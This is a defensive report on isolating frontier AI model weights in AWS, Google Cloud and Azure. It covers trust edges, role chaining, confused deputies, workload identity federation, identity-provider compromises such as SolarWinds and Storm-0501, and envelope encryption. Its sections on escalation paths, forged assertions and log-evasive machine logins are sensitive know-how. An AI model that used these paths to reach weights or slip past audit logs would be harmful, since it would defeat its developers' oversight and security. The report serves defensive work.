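OpenAI's 2024 post describes the company's research environments at the time, which ran on Azure and used Kubernetes, software that schedules and manages programs across many machines. Kubernetes policies restricted what each program could do, and network rules blocked outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI added gVisor, which puts another layer of isolation around a program. Researchers requested access through an internal service called AccessManager, which used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles so that people would not request broad ones. Humans could correct the suggestions. OpenAI also had an outside security consultancy try to break in.

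The post does not say how many Azure subscriptions these environments used. It mentions "research storage accounts" that contain model weights, but an Azure storage account holds data within a subscription, so the phrase doesn't show whether the weights were kept in a separate subscription.

The August 2026 post shows that adding boundaries later can be disruptive. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, the permissions that people and programs hold all the time. It applied the strictest requirements to cyber-related work and to Astra, a new model it thought might have critical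 hacking abilities.

On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to the new environments. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large RL run on August 28, after holding it back until the new requirements were in place. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that separated its accounts before its models could exploit software flaws would probably avoid some of that cost and delay.

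Anthropic made similar changes, most of them before the incidents it disclosed in July. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and retired some shared internal services. It says its training and evaluation workloads have typically run in isolated environments separate from its production systems. That supports the split between the training, evaluation and inference accounts, though Anthropic does not say whether it isolates these workloads with separate cloud accounts.

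Both companies removed shared services. A program that every account relies on can connect accounts that the permissions keep apart. In the ten-account layout, that risk is greatest in the build and security-tooling accounts.

Anthropic has also explored a much stricter design, in which the most sensitive systems have no connection to outside networks. In its May 2026 roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. According to the October update, it has since built prototype environments and run workloads in them to learn how much they would reduce productivity, and it plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. The roadmap does not give a figure for the productivity loss, which would matter a great deal to a developer deciding how far to restrict 200 researchers.

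Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers, and OpenAI withheld the details of how it detects intruders. Not wanting to help attackers is a reasonable motive for keeping an account map private, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how well either company has separated its systems.

Other developers have published safety policies, which mostly concern how much protection a model needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies, including Meta. xAI (2026) has also published a framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) matches several levels of security to the risk a model poses. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers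 for models that people could misuse. A developer could try to meet such a standard with ten accounts, or with fewer accounts and stronger controls inside each.

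## How access passes from one account to another

Three of the hypothetical developer's other accounts can read files from the weights account: training, evaluation and inference. Any other account can also reach those files if a person or program in it can act inside one of those three. A trust edge is a permission that lets a principal in one account act in another. An attacker with one stolen login can follow trust edges from account to account, so the blast radius depends more on those edges than on the number of accounts.

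### Taking on a role in AWS

A researcher's job in the research sandbox sometimes has to start a test in the evaluation account. The job runs under a role in the sandbox account, which could be called "sandbox-job", and the evaluation account has a role for starting tests, "eval-submit". AWS's *How to use trust policies with IAM roles* and AWS's *Methods to assume a role* describe how a program gets from one role to the other:

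1. An engineer in the evaluation account gives eval-submit two policies. The permissions policy lists what the role can do. The trust policy lists who can take it on, in this case only sandbox-job.
2. An administrator of the sandbox account gives sandbox-job permission to take on eval-submit. AWS checks both accounts, as it does when someone reads a file across accounts.
3. The job asks AWS for the role and receives temporary credentials with eval-submit's permissions.
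4. The job signs its requests with those credentials until they expire. They last an hour by default. The minimum is 15 minutes, and the engineer can set a maximum of between 1 and 12 hours for each role.

Using one role's credentials to take on another is called role chaining. AWS limits chained credentials to one hour, even if the role has a longer maximum. If a thief copies them to another computer, they stop working within the hour. But the limit does little against an intruder who still controls the sandbox job, because the intruder can keep using the job to request new credentials.

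A trust policy can also require requests to assume a role to come from the company's network. AWS points out that this doesn't restrict where somebody can use the role's credentials afterwards. Restricting that requires a separate condition in another policy.

Chaining can make logs hard to follow, because the evaluation account's log shows eval-submit rather than the researcher who started the job. To fix this, the company's sign-in system can attach a "source identity", such as an email address, to a person's session. AWS records it in the logs and keeps it when the session takes on another role. The next role's trust policy has to permit the source identity, or the request fails.

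### Impersonating a service account on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, a principal that wants another identity's permissions impersonates a service account. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* describes two ways to give someone the use of one:

- The Service Account Token Creator role lets a principal request short-lived credentials for the service account directly.
- The Service Account User role includes a permission called actAs, which lets a principal attach the service account to a new machine or job. The principal can't request credentials itself, but code running on that machine can.

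To let the sandbox job start tests, an administrator can grant the job's own service account the Token Creator role on a service account in the evaluation project. The job can then request a token and do whatever the evaluation service account can do. A token lasts up to an hour by default, or up to 12 hours if an organization policy allows it. As with other Google Cloud roles, granting this one on a whole project or folder covers every service account inside it, so the administrator should grant it only on the evaluation service account.

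According to Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts*, a single request can also pass through a chain of service accounts, provided each one has the Token Creator role on the next. The final token represents only the last account. If the sandbox job can reach a weights-reading account through a build service account, the policy on the weights-reading account lists only the build account. An engineer who reviews that policy alone will miss the sandbox job.

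The signBlob and signJwt permissions let a principal sign data as a service account and also obtain access tokens for it. An engineer who puts one of them in a custom role so that a program can sign download links also lets the program impersonate the account.

According to Google Cloud, a short-lived credential can't generate a new access token for the same service account, so a thief can't renew a stolen token. An AWS role can assume itself to renew its access only if its trust policy names the role or its whole account.

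### Managed identities on Azure

Azure's directory, Microsoft Entra ID, represents each application with an object called a service principal. A managed identity is a type of service principal that only Azure resources can use, and Azure manages its credentials.

Microsoft's *Discover the managed identities authentication flow* describes how a managed identity works on a virtual machine. When an engineer turns on the identity, Azure creates a service principal in the directory that the machine's subscription trusts. Azure then configures a local address on the machine where programs can request tokens. After an administrator assigns the identity a role, a program on the machine can get a token and use it for tasks such as reading a file.

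The developer's subscriptions share one directory, so an administrator can give a machine in the evaluation subscription a reading role directly on the weights storage, without the machine having to take on a second role. That role assignment is the trust edge, and it lasts until somebody removes it, even though each token expires.

Any program that can make web requests from an Azure virtual machine can ask for a token for the machine's managed identity, according to Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM to acquire an access token*. If a researcher's test code runs on the same machine as the program that loads the model, it can get the same access to the weights. Some managed identities can be shared by several machines, in which case a break-in on any one machine exposes everything the identity can access.

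An ordinary service principal can sign in with a secret key, potentially from any computer. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) recommends replacing such keys with managed identities for most services. Tafani-Dereeper works for Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security products.

### Trusting a whole account

An AWS trust policy can name a single role or an entire account. To name an account, an engineer writes its number followed by ":root". This covers every principal in the account that has permission to take on the role the policy is attached to, although it looks like a reference to the root user.

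If eval-submit's trust policy named the whole sandbox account, a sandbox administrator who gave a group of researchers permission to take on "any role", perhaps to fix an unrelated problem, would also let all of them enter the evaluation account. Token Security, a vendor, notes that companies usually restrict development and sandbox accounts less than production accounts. The sandbox in the ten-account layout is a poor account to trust as a whole because researchers install packages from the internet there.

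AWS recommends naming specific roles in a trust policy where possible. If the policy lists a role as its principal, AWS ties the entry to that role's unique internal ID, so someone who deletes the role and creates another with the same name doesn't get access. If the policy instead trusts the account on condition that the caller's role has a certain name, the replacement role does get access. Some customers use a pattern that matches every role under a certain path, which lets anyone who can create roles under that path give themselves access. The evaluation, training and inference accounts should list exact roles for anything that leads to the weights.

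### The confused deputy

Companies often give outside vendors access to their cloud accounts. The hypothetical developer might hire one to track its spending on training. A stranger could then trick the vendor into using its access on the stranger's behalf, which is known as the confused deputy problem. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains it roughly as follows:

1. The developer creates a role in its training account, writes a trust policy that names the vendor's AWS account, and gives the vendor the role's identifier.
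2. Another customer of the vendor learns or guesses the identifier, which is not secret, and enters it on the vendor's website as its own.
3. The vendor's software asks AWS for the role. The request comes from the vendor's account, so AWS issues the credentials.
4. The software uses the developer's account while working for the other customer.

The remedy is an external ID, which the vendor generates separately for each customer and includes whenever its software requests a role on that customer's behalf. If the developer's ID is 12345, the developer's trust policy accepts only requests that contain 12345. A request made for the other customer contains 67890, so AWS refuses it.

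An external ID works even if the stranger knows it, because the stranger can't make the vendor send it. It fails if the vendor lets customers choose their own IDs. AWS tells vendors to test each new role without the correct ID, and not to store the role's identifier if the request succeeds. The developer doesn't need external IDs between its own ten accounts, where the risk rarely arises. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS' AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) says they are probably unnecessary when a program takes on roles only for mutually trusted services, though still useful as an extra defense.

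An attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems can send the right ID, so the vendor's role should cover only billing data. The developer has no reason to create a vendor role in the weights account or the key account.

AWS services can also be confused deputies. The log-archive account has to let CloudTrail write to its bucket. If the bucket's policy allows CloudTrail without conditions, a stranger who knows the bucket's name can set up logging in an unrelated account and send those logs to the developer's archive. AWS recommends a condition that checks which account or organization the service is acting for. A resource control policy can apply the same check to every storage bucket in the organization. The developer should add one because its other resource control policy, which keeps outsiders away from the weights bucket, exempts AWS services.

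### Attaching a powerful role to a new machine

Cloud providers let an engineer attach a role to a new machine so that programs on it have credentials from the start. An engineer who is allowed to attach any role can start a machine with the most powerful role in the account, log in and use that role's credentials, even without permission to take on the role directly.

AWS requires a permission called PassRole to attach a role to a computing resource. NCC Group explains that for virtual machines and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand), the role must also belong to the same account as the person attaching it. An attacker therefore can't use PassRole to enter another account directly, but can use it to get a role that the other account already trusts.

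A policy's name does not always make clear that it allows this. Tafani-Dereeper gives the example of AWSMarketplaceFullAccess, a ready-made AWS policy that sounds as though it only concerns buying software. Someone who has it can start a machine with a privileged role and become a full administrator of the account.

Google's actAs permission carries the same risk. Two older services, App Engine and Cloud Composer, did not always check for this permission. Google Cloud offers organization policies that enforce the check. On any cloud, the safe approach is to list the exact roles that each person or pipeline may attach.

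Permission to run commands on an existing machine can have the same effect. Google Cloud warns that if a developer logs in to a machine and uses its attached service account, the audit logs record only the service account. The logs usually record both identities when somebody impersonates the service account instead. An attacker might therefore prefer to use the machine.

### Default service accounts and build pipelines

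Some Google Cloud services create a default service account, which programs use unless an engineer chooses another. For years, these accounts automatically received the Editor role on their project, which lets them create and delete resources in most Google Cloud services. Google Cloud blocks this automatic grant in all organizations created since May 3, 2024. It says the block does not affect older organizations, so a developer with one has to block the grant itself and remove the Editor roles already granted.

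According to Google Cloud, the default account that runs build pipelines in its Cloud Build service may also have broader permissions than a customer needs, including access to any storage bucket in the project. In 2024, Google changed the default account for new projects, but projects that had already run a build kept the old one. Google says the most secure option is generally for the customer to choose the account.

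A pipeline that installs software in many accounts is a bigger risk, because each of those accounts has to trust it. Anyone who controls the pipeline controls the whole layout if, for convenience, all ten accounts have an administrator role called "deploy" that the pipeline can assume.

The hypothetical developer can avoid this in three ways. It can create a separate deployment role for each destination and let only one pipeline use each role. It can limit those roles to updating software, without permission to change policies or attach roles that read weights. And it can leave deployment roles out of the weights account, since no programs run there. The developer still needs to review the code that the pipelines install.

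### Exchanging an outside identity for cloud credentials

Many pipelines run outside the cloud, for example on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and run automated jobs. Developers used to give these pipelines a permanent cloud key, which anyone who stole it could use. Workload identity federation replaces the key with a short exchange:

1. The pipeline asks GitHub for a token. GitHub signs it and includes the issuer (GitHub), the subject (typically the repository and branch the job comes from) and the audience (the service meant to accept the token).
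2. The pipeline sends the token to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the token with conditions that the customer has set.
4. If everything matches, the provider returns short-lived credentials. On Google Cloud, the pipeline can then use its new identity to impersonate a service account.

The conditions matter because GitHub issues tokens to all its users, so a stranger's token also has a valid signature and the same issuer. AWS advises customers to check the audience, especially with issuers that serve many customers, but a stranger's pipeline can request a token for the same audience. The conditions therefore have to use the subject to distinguish the developer's pipelines from everyone else's.

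Suppose that the developer's GitHub organization is called "examplelab" and its deployment code is in a repository called "deploy".

| Condition on the subject | Whose pipelines match |
|---|---|
| None | Any GitHub user's |
| Starts with "repo:examplelab" | The developer's, plus those of a stranger who registers "examplelab-tools" |
| Starts with "repo:examplelab/" | Any repository the developer owns, including researchers' experiments |
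| Exactly the "deploy" repository and its main branch | The deployment pipeline's |

If the slash is missing, outsiders can get access. The third condition blocks them, but any researcher who can create a repository can still get the deployment pipeline's access, so the developer should use the exact match.

On AWS, a role can accept tokens from an outside issuer only if the role's account has registered that issuer. If the developer leaves GitHub unregistered in the weights and key accounts, roles there can't accept GitHub's tokens, even if the conditions in their trust policies are too loose.

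### How common the weak points are

Most of the available measurements come from companies that sell security products. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) is vendor data of this kind, based on thousands of Datadog customers that use AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. Datadog collected most of the data in September 2026. Among organizations that run pipelines on GitHub, it used cloud logs to find out how those pipelines signed in:

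| How the organization's pipelines sign in | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by exchanging tokens | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| Both ways | 22% | 13% | 52% |
| Only with long-lived keys | 24% | 65% | 43% |

The AWS figure for token exchange alone was 45% in the 2025 edition, so practice on AWS is improving. But a successful exchange in the logs doesn't show how strict the conditions were, so some of the 54% may have conditions that would let outsiders in.

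Datadog also looked for data perimeters, which are rules that allow requests only from expected accounts, organizations or networks. It found them at 55% of organizations on AWS, up from 40% in 2025. Most used policies on individual storage buckets. Only 2.3% used service control policies for this purpose and 0.4% used resource control policies, both of which can cover many accounts at once. These figures probably overstate protection, because Datadog counted an organization if any statement in any relevant policy contained a condition on its list, even if that statement protected nothing important. The list also grew in 2026, which may account for some of the increase.

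The share of organizations running virtual machines in their AWS management account rose from 9% in 2025 to 14%. An intruder who takes over one of those machines may be able to reach every account in the organization.

The only figures on third-party access and virtual machines with excessive permissions are older ones. Datadog (2024) reported that more than 18% of AWS virtual machines and 33% of those on Google Cloud had sensitive permissions. It also found that 10% of third-party integrations had risky permissions, such as access to all the data in an account, and that 2% of the roles created for third parties did not require an external ID. In an earlier test, the security company Praetorian found that 37% of 90 vendors had not implemented external IDs correctly, according to FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access*. This is compatible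 with Datadog's 2% figure, because a role can require an external ID that the vendor handles badly.

These studies count individual weak points but don't measure how often several permissions combine into a path between accounts. That measurement would be more useful to a developer protecting model weights.

### Three permitted steps to the weights

The ten-account layout gives the research sandbox no access to weights files. An intruder who took over a researcher's job there could still reach them if the evaluation engineers had made eval-submit slightly too permissive. The intruder's path would also use eval-loader, the only role in the evaluation account that can read weights.

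| Step | What the job does | What permits it | Why the developer allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes on eval-submit in the evaluation account | eval-submit's trust policy and sandbox-job's own permissions | Researchers need to start tests |
| 2 | Starts a machine there with eval-loader attached | eval-submit may start machines and attach "any role in this account" | Different tests need different roles |
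| 3 | Reads the checkpoint from the new machine | eval-loader's permissions and the policy on the weights bucket | The evaluation account has to load the model it tests |

No single policy gives the sandbox access to the weights, and each policy looks reasonable by itself. The custody team could inspect the weights bucket's policy every day and find only eval-loader, which is supposed to have access. The team that runs the sandbox would see only a permission to start tests.

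Several other defenses fail too. A rule that blocks outsiders has no effect because every request comes from inside the organization. Encryption doesn't stop the intruder because the key account has to let eval-loader decrypt the checkpoint for tests to run. The one-hour limit on chained credentials doesn't help because starting a machine takes only minutes, and AWS gives the new machine its own credentials and keeps renewing them. The intruder would still have to get the weights past the evaluation account's limits on outgoing data.

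The developer could break the path at any of the three steps. Removing the first would stop researchers from starting tests, and removing the third would stop the evaluation account from loading models. The second is the easiest to change. An engineer edits one line of eval-submit's permissions, replacing "any role in this account" with a single role, "eval-test", which can query a running model and save results but can't read weights. Only the evaluation account's scheduling program can then start machines with eval-loader. Researchers can still run their tests, and the other two policies stay as they are.

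Grants on Google Cloud are cumulative, so an administrator has to delete any Service Account User grant on the whole evaluation project and add one on eval-test alone. On Azure, the administrator would limit which managed identities the researchers' jobs can attach to machines.

The edit closes the path only if eval-submit has no other way to use eval-loader. Eval-submit must not be able to run commands on the existing model servers, change its own permissions, or take on a role that can do either. Ten accounts with 20 roles each would have 200 roles and 39,800 possible links from one role to another, so the developer needs software to search for such paths.

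An engineer in a hurry could also undo the fix later by restoring "any role in this account" when a test fails because it lacks a role. The developer can guard against this with a service control policy on the evaluation account that stops everyone except the scheduler from attaching eval-loader. The engineer's change would then not reopen the path, and only someone with authority over the organization's policies could lift the restriction.

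## One sign-in system for every account

The people who control the organization's policies usually sign in through the same identity provider as the 200 researchers. Companies like this arrangement because each employee needs only one login, and closing it when someone leaves ends their access everywhere. But all ten accounts then rely on one system to identify users, so anyone who controls that system can enter any of the accounts by posing as a user who already has access.

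### From a login to a role

Suppose one of the four people on the custody team has to inspect a damaged weights file. The sign-in works roughly like this:

1. She signs in to the identity provider with a password and a second factor, such as a code or a hardware key.
2. The identity provider sends the cloud an assertion, a signed message that identifies her. According to the NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), sign-in systems often use a standard called SAML for this.
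3. The cloud checks the signature against a certificate that the developer registered earlier, then looks up her groups.
4. One of them, "weights-custody", maps to a role in the weights account. The cloud starts a session with that role's permissions, and she doesn't have to sign in again until it ends.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in service | IAM Identity Center | Cloud Identity | Microsoft Entra ID |
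| How a group gets a role | An administrator assigns the group a "permission set" for an account, and Identity Center creates the role there | An administrator grants the group a role on a project, a folder or the organization | An administrator assigns the group a role on a resource, a subscription or a management group |
| How the service's top administrator could enter the weights account | Join the group, or assign a new permission set | Join the group, or become an organization administrator | Join the group, or take control of every subscription |

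All three services can also accept assertions from an outside identity provider such as Okta, so one login can work for office software and several clouds.

### How one person can pass all ten boundaries

An identity administrator who turned against the developer could join weights-custody, or reset a custody member's password and register a new second factor. Either change would happen in the directory and leave the policies in the weights account unchanged, so the custody team would not detect it by reviewing those policies.

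A thief who has the identity provider's signing key can write and sign an assertion that names a real custody member, without changing any groups. The cloud checks the signature but doesn't confirm with the provider that anyone signed in, so the thief needs no password or second factor.

Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights doesn't stop this thief, who can forge one assertion for the requester and another for the approver. The thief can then forge a third to get into the key account. The layout was supposed to require people from two teams to work together, but the thief can impersonate all of them with one stolen signing key.

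Guardrail policies help only until a thief signs in as someone who can change them. Even then, the developer can find out later what the thief took if nobody can override the storage lock on the log archive.

The security of SAML and cloud sign-in services depends on the systems that check logins, assign privileges and sign assertions. An attacker who takes over one of those systems can abuse every account's trust in it. The NSA does not regard such abuse as a flaw in SAML or in the sign-in services.

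### Forged assertions in the SolarWinds campaign

In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in Orion, a network-management product made by SolarWinds. The US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2020) reports that once inside a customer's network, the intruders sometimes stole the key that signed the customer's assertions. The key was typically on the server that handled sign-ins, where anyone with administrative rights could read it from storage or memory. The intruders could then forge an assertion for any user, with any lifetime. Every system that trusted the key's certificate would accept the forged assertion, including other vendors' clouds.

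The boundary between the office network and the cloud no longer protected these customers. The intruders mainly read email and files, often by adding their own credentials to applications that already had permission to read mail. Microsoft doesn't describe them moving from one Azure subscription to another. The campaign is therefore good evidence that forged assertions work, but weaker evidence about how they would affect a layout like the hypothetical developer's.

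*Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, suggests comparing cloud sign-ins with the identity provider's own records. A forged assertion produces a sign-in with no matching event at the provider. The hypothetical developer could check every session in the weights account this way, because only four people sign in there, and only occasionally. It would also need to keep the records for a long time. CISA warned that Microsoft's standard logs were unlikely to go back more than 90 days, but the earliest active malicious file on Microsoft's list dated from ten months before its report.

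### Stolen sessions at Okta

Okta is an identity provider. An intruder had access to its customer support system from September 28 to October 17, 2023, according to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* by Okta's chief security officer (Bradbury, 2023). An employee had saved the password of a support-system service account to a personal Google account, which was the most likely source of the leak.

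The intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers. Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic that customers had uploaded to help Okta diagnose problems, and these contained session tokens. A session token shows that its holder has already signed in, so a thief can use one to skip the password and the second factor. The intruder took over sessions at five customers. One was the internet company Cloudflare, where an employee had included a token in a support ticket, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

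The case shows that a supplier's help desk can expose a customer's sign-in system, however well the customer has arranged its accounts. Bradbury doesn't say what the intruder reached inside those five companies, so it's unclear whether any cloud account boundary failed. The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta missed the downloads for 14 days because opening a file from a different tab created a different kind of log entry. Software credentials held by suppliers carry a similar risk. The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In to 173 Microsoft 365* (2026) describes one backup-service credential that worked across 173 customers' tenants.

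Okta later found that the intruder had also downloaded a report of names and email addresses (*October Customer Support Security Incident*, 2023). In November 2026, Microsoft confirmed that attackers had read administrators' email addresses from one of its Entra services, but no passwords or valid keys, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (2026). Attackers can't sign in with either list alone, but both would help them choose whom to phone while pretending to be IT support.

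### Storm-0501 and the administrator without a second factor

The clearest failure of account boundaries is in Microsoft (2025), an account of a criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-0501. The victim was a large company whose subsidiaries had separate Azure tenants. The group had already taken control of part of the office network. It then proceeded as follows:

1. It tried to sign in to one tenant as several privileged users, but second-factor requirements and other sign-in rules blocked it.
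2. It moved through the connected office networks to a server that synchronized staff logins with another tenant. There it found a non-human account that had Global Administrator, Entra's most powerful role, and no second factor.
3. It reset that account's password in the office network, and the synchronization copied the new password to the cloud. When the group signed in, Entra asked it to register a second factor, so it registered its own.
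4. Another rule required a device that belonged to both the office network and Entra. The group tried different company machines until it found a server that qualified.
5. A single operation gave it control over access to every subscription in the tenant. It then made itself Owner of all the subscriptions available.

The group also made the tenant trust a certificate that the group controlled, which let it forge sign-in assertions for almost any user. It copied data out of storage, deleted as much as it could and demanded a ransom.

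The subscription boundaries made almost no difference, because every subscription trusted the same directory. If the hypothetical developer's ten accounts had been subscriptions in that tenant, the fifth step would have exposed the weights, keys and logs together. Some storage survived because the group couldn't remove some of the policies that prevented deletion. Such policies would protect the developer's logs, but they wouldn't stop a thief from reading the weights.

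### Hijacked employees in 2026

Microsoft (2026) reports that a group called Storm-2949 apparently persuaded IT staff and senior managers to approve second-factor prompts. The attackers could then reset the employees' passwords and register their own phones, without needing control of the identity system.

Some of those employees had powerful roles on several Azure subscriptions, and the attackers used those roles to copy data from storage and databases. One employee was Owner of a vault of passwords and other secrets, and the attackers read dozens of them in four minutes. Narrower permissions blocked other attempts. The attackers couldn't add credentials to a service principal because the hijacked user lacked permission, and they couldn't open the vault with a virtual machine's identity.

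The subscription boundaries failed here because the same employees had roles on both sides of them. The ten-account layout has two limits that the Global Administrator login hijacked by Storm-0501 did not. A hijacked researcher's login would give no access to the weights account, and an attacker using a custody member's login would still need a colleague's approval.

### Hardware keys and managed devices

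Hardware security keys defend well against most fake sign-in pages. The key ties its response to the real site's address, so a fake site can't reuse it. Okta reports in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Inception Extortion Brand Tied to SSO Vishing Campaign* (2026) that one phone-phishing group's tools could not get past this kind of authentication. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, recommends hardware keys for privileged roles and access only from company-managed devices.

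In September, Microsoft (2026) described attackers who phoned employees and persuaded them to enter a code on Microsoft's genuine sign-in page. Entering the code sent a valid token to the attacker's computer. A hardware key would not stop this attack because it works normally on the genuine page, so the developer should turn off code-based sign-in for anyone who can reach the weights.

A caller might also persuade the help desk to replace a "lost" key. Mandiant suggests a live video call in which the employee holds up a government ID, plus approval from the employee's manager. The custody team has only four people, so the developer could require them to replace keys in person. A managed-device rule also needs care, because Storm-0501 satisfied one by finding a company server that qualified.

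None of this stops someone who can forge assertions. After SolarWinds, Microsoft advised customers to consider protecting the signing key with hardware. That makes the key much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the sign-in server might still be able to use it there.

### Temporary access and changes to groups

If the four custody members could always read the weights, there would be 4 × 168 = 672 hours of usable access each week. If they instead made two requests a week between them, each for two hours of access, there would be four hours. A thief who hijacked one member's account would usually find that it had no access, and would have to make a request that a colleague might question. Mandiant recommends this arrangement for Azure's top administrators, with a written reason and an approval for each request.

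Approvals offer less protection when the approval system trusts the same identity provider, as it often does. In one intrusion in Microsoft's September report, the attacker's session reached a service for managing approvals within three minutes of the first sign-in attempt. An identity administrator might also be able to change who counts as an approver. The developer can reduce both risks by having approvers sign each decision with a hardware key that the weights account recognizes directly, so that a forged login would not be enough to approve a request.

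Changes to weights-custody and similar groups should also need two approvers. Otherwise, one identity administrator can add a member, use the access and remove the member. Administrators could propose each change in a file, and a program could apply it once two people had approved it. The security team should receive an alert if a group changes in any other way, because a top administrator can probably bypass the program. This rule adds little work, since the custody team rarely changes, but it doesn't protect against forged assertions, because a thief who can impersonate an existing member has no reason to add a new one.

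### Permissions that no directory group can grant

The developer could instead keep the company's main login out of the weights account. On AWS, the developer would assign no permission sets there and have the custody team sign in through a separate system. An Identity Center administrator could still assign a permission set, which would create a role in the account. A service control policy can make that role useless by denying every action in the account to roles that Identity Center creates, which can be identified by their path. The people who manage the policy must also sign in through the separate system, or a thief could use the main login to sign in as one of them and remove the policy.

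This doesn't work inside a single Azure tenant. As Storm-0501 demonstrated, a Global Administrator can take control of a subscription whatever roles its owner has assigned. Google Cloud has much the same problem, because the top administrator of Cloud Identity can become an administrator of the whole organization. The developer therefore needs a second tenant on Azure, or a second organization with its own Cloud Identity account on Google Cloud.

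### A second identity system for the weights

If only the weights account had a separate login, someone who controlled the main directory could still sign in as an evaluation engineer and read the checkpoint through eval-loader. The separate login therefore has to cover everyone who can change roles or install software in the training, evaluation, inference and build accounts, as well as the custody and key teams. That might be 40 people instead of seven. The 200 researchers could stay in the main directory and query models through a gateway.

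There are good arguments against a second sign-in system. When an employee leaves, the company may close the main login and forget the other one. Mandiant advises companies to limit accounts on cloud applications that the central identity provider doesn't manage. A second system also needs its own monitoring. At the company Storm-0501 attacked, only one tenant had Microsoft's device-security product, and the attackers checked machines for it, apparently to avoid those that had it. A second system also adds administrator accounts that attackers can steal. Storm-0501 failed to get into one tenant, then found a badly protected administrator account in another.

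A small directory makes the first problem manageable. The personnel system can be allowed to disable logins in it but not to create or restore them. An attacker who took over the personnel system could then lock out the custody team but couldn't join it. Someone should also compare the 40 names with the staff list every week.

The other two objections are more serious, but the company Storm-0501 attacked is a poor model for what the developer would build. Its office networks had trust relationships with one another, and at least one was synchronized with more than one tenant. Microsoft recommends that top administrators have cloud-only accounts with no ties to the office network. The developer should apply that rule to all 40 people in its second directory, give no software account an administrator role there, prevent the main help desk from resetting logins, and send the directory's logs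 to the security team from the first day.

For most companies, one well-run identity provider is probably safer than two that the same staff must divide their time between. A frontier developer has more reason to take on the extra work of running a second, because it can't revoke stolen weights. If it can't staff and monitor a second provider properly, it should first secure the main one and remove every unnecessary route from it to the weights.

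## Keeping the encryption keys in a separate account or outside the cloud

A thief who steals an encrypted file also needs the key to read it. The hypothetical developer therefore encrypts its weights and keeps the keys in the key account. The key team has no access to the weights account, and the custody team has no standing access to the keys.

### Envelope encryption of a 2 TB checkpoint

Cloud key services, such as AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), keep their most important keys inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use keys without releasing them. Passing 2 TB of weights through these devices would be impractical, so providers use envelope encryption, in which the storage service encrypts each file with a data key and KMS encrypts the data key with a wrapping key. Microsoft calls the wrapping key a "key encryption key".

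If the developer splits its 2 TB checkpoint into 1,000 files of 2 GB and gives each file its own 32-byte (256-bit) data key, KMS has to process only 32 kilobytes of keys for the whole checkpoint.

| Item | Where it is |
|---|---|
| 1,000 encrypted files | Weights account |
| 1,000 encrypted data keys | Weights account, stored with the files |
| Wrapping key | Key account, inside the hardware security modules |
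| Data key in usable form | The storage service's memory, while it encrypts or decrypts a file |

When the evaluation account loads the model on AWS, it uses the eval-loader role and repeats these steps for each file:

1. Eval-loader asks the storage service for the file. AWS checks the role's permissions and the bucket's policy, as it does for any read.
2. The storage service sends the encrypted data key to KMS on eval-loader's behalf.
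3. KMS checks that eval-loader's permissions and the wrapping key's policy both allow it to decrypt.
4. KMS decrypts the data key and returns it to the storage service.
5. The storage service decrypts the file and sends it to the machine over an encrypted connection.

AWS's *Request quotas* explains that each download of a file encrypted this way causes one decryption request, so loading the checkpoint causes 1,000. AWS logs requests to KMS by default, so the key account's log would show eval-loader's decryptions even if nobody had turned on data events for the weights bucket. An optional setting, bucket keys, reduces the number of requests by reusing keys, but it makes the log less detailed.

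### The key account as a second lock

On AWS, a custody team member with full control of the bucket can list and delete the files, but the storage service won't decrypt them for anyone who lacks permission to use the key. The key team can manage the keys, but the bucket's policy doesn't let it read the files. The developer can also encrypt the files with its own software before uploading them (client-side encryption), so an administrator who copies them gets only encrypted data.

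On Google Cloud and Azure, the storage service usually uses the wrapping key under its own identity and decrypts a file for anyone who has permission to read it. If an engineer mistakenly gave all 200 researchers a reading role on the folder that contains the weights project, the storage service would decrypt the weights for them, even with the key in another project. The separate key would still let the developer cut off all reading at once. To check each reader separately on these clouds, the developer needs client-side encryption, which requires each reader to request the data key directly.

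In plain language, the policy on the AWS wrapping key might contain four rules:

1. The key team may change this policy, disable the key and schedule its deletion. It may not decrypt.
2. Eval-loader and the matching role in the inference account may decrypt, but only through the storage service and only for files in the weights bucket.
3. The training account's role may do the same, and may also request data keys for new files.
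4. The key team may let one named member of the custody team decrypt, after a second member has approved the request.

AWS refuses everyone else. The custody team would use the fourth rule to inspect a damaged file, for example.

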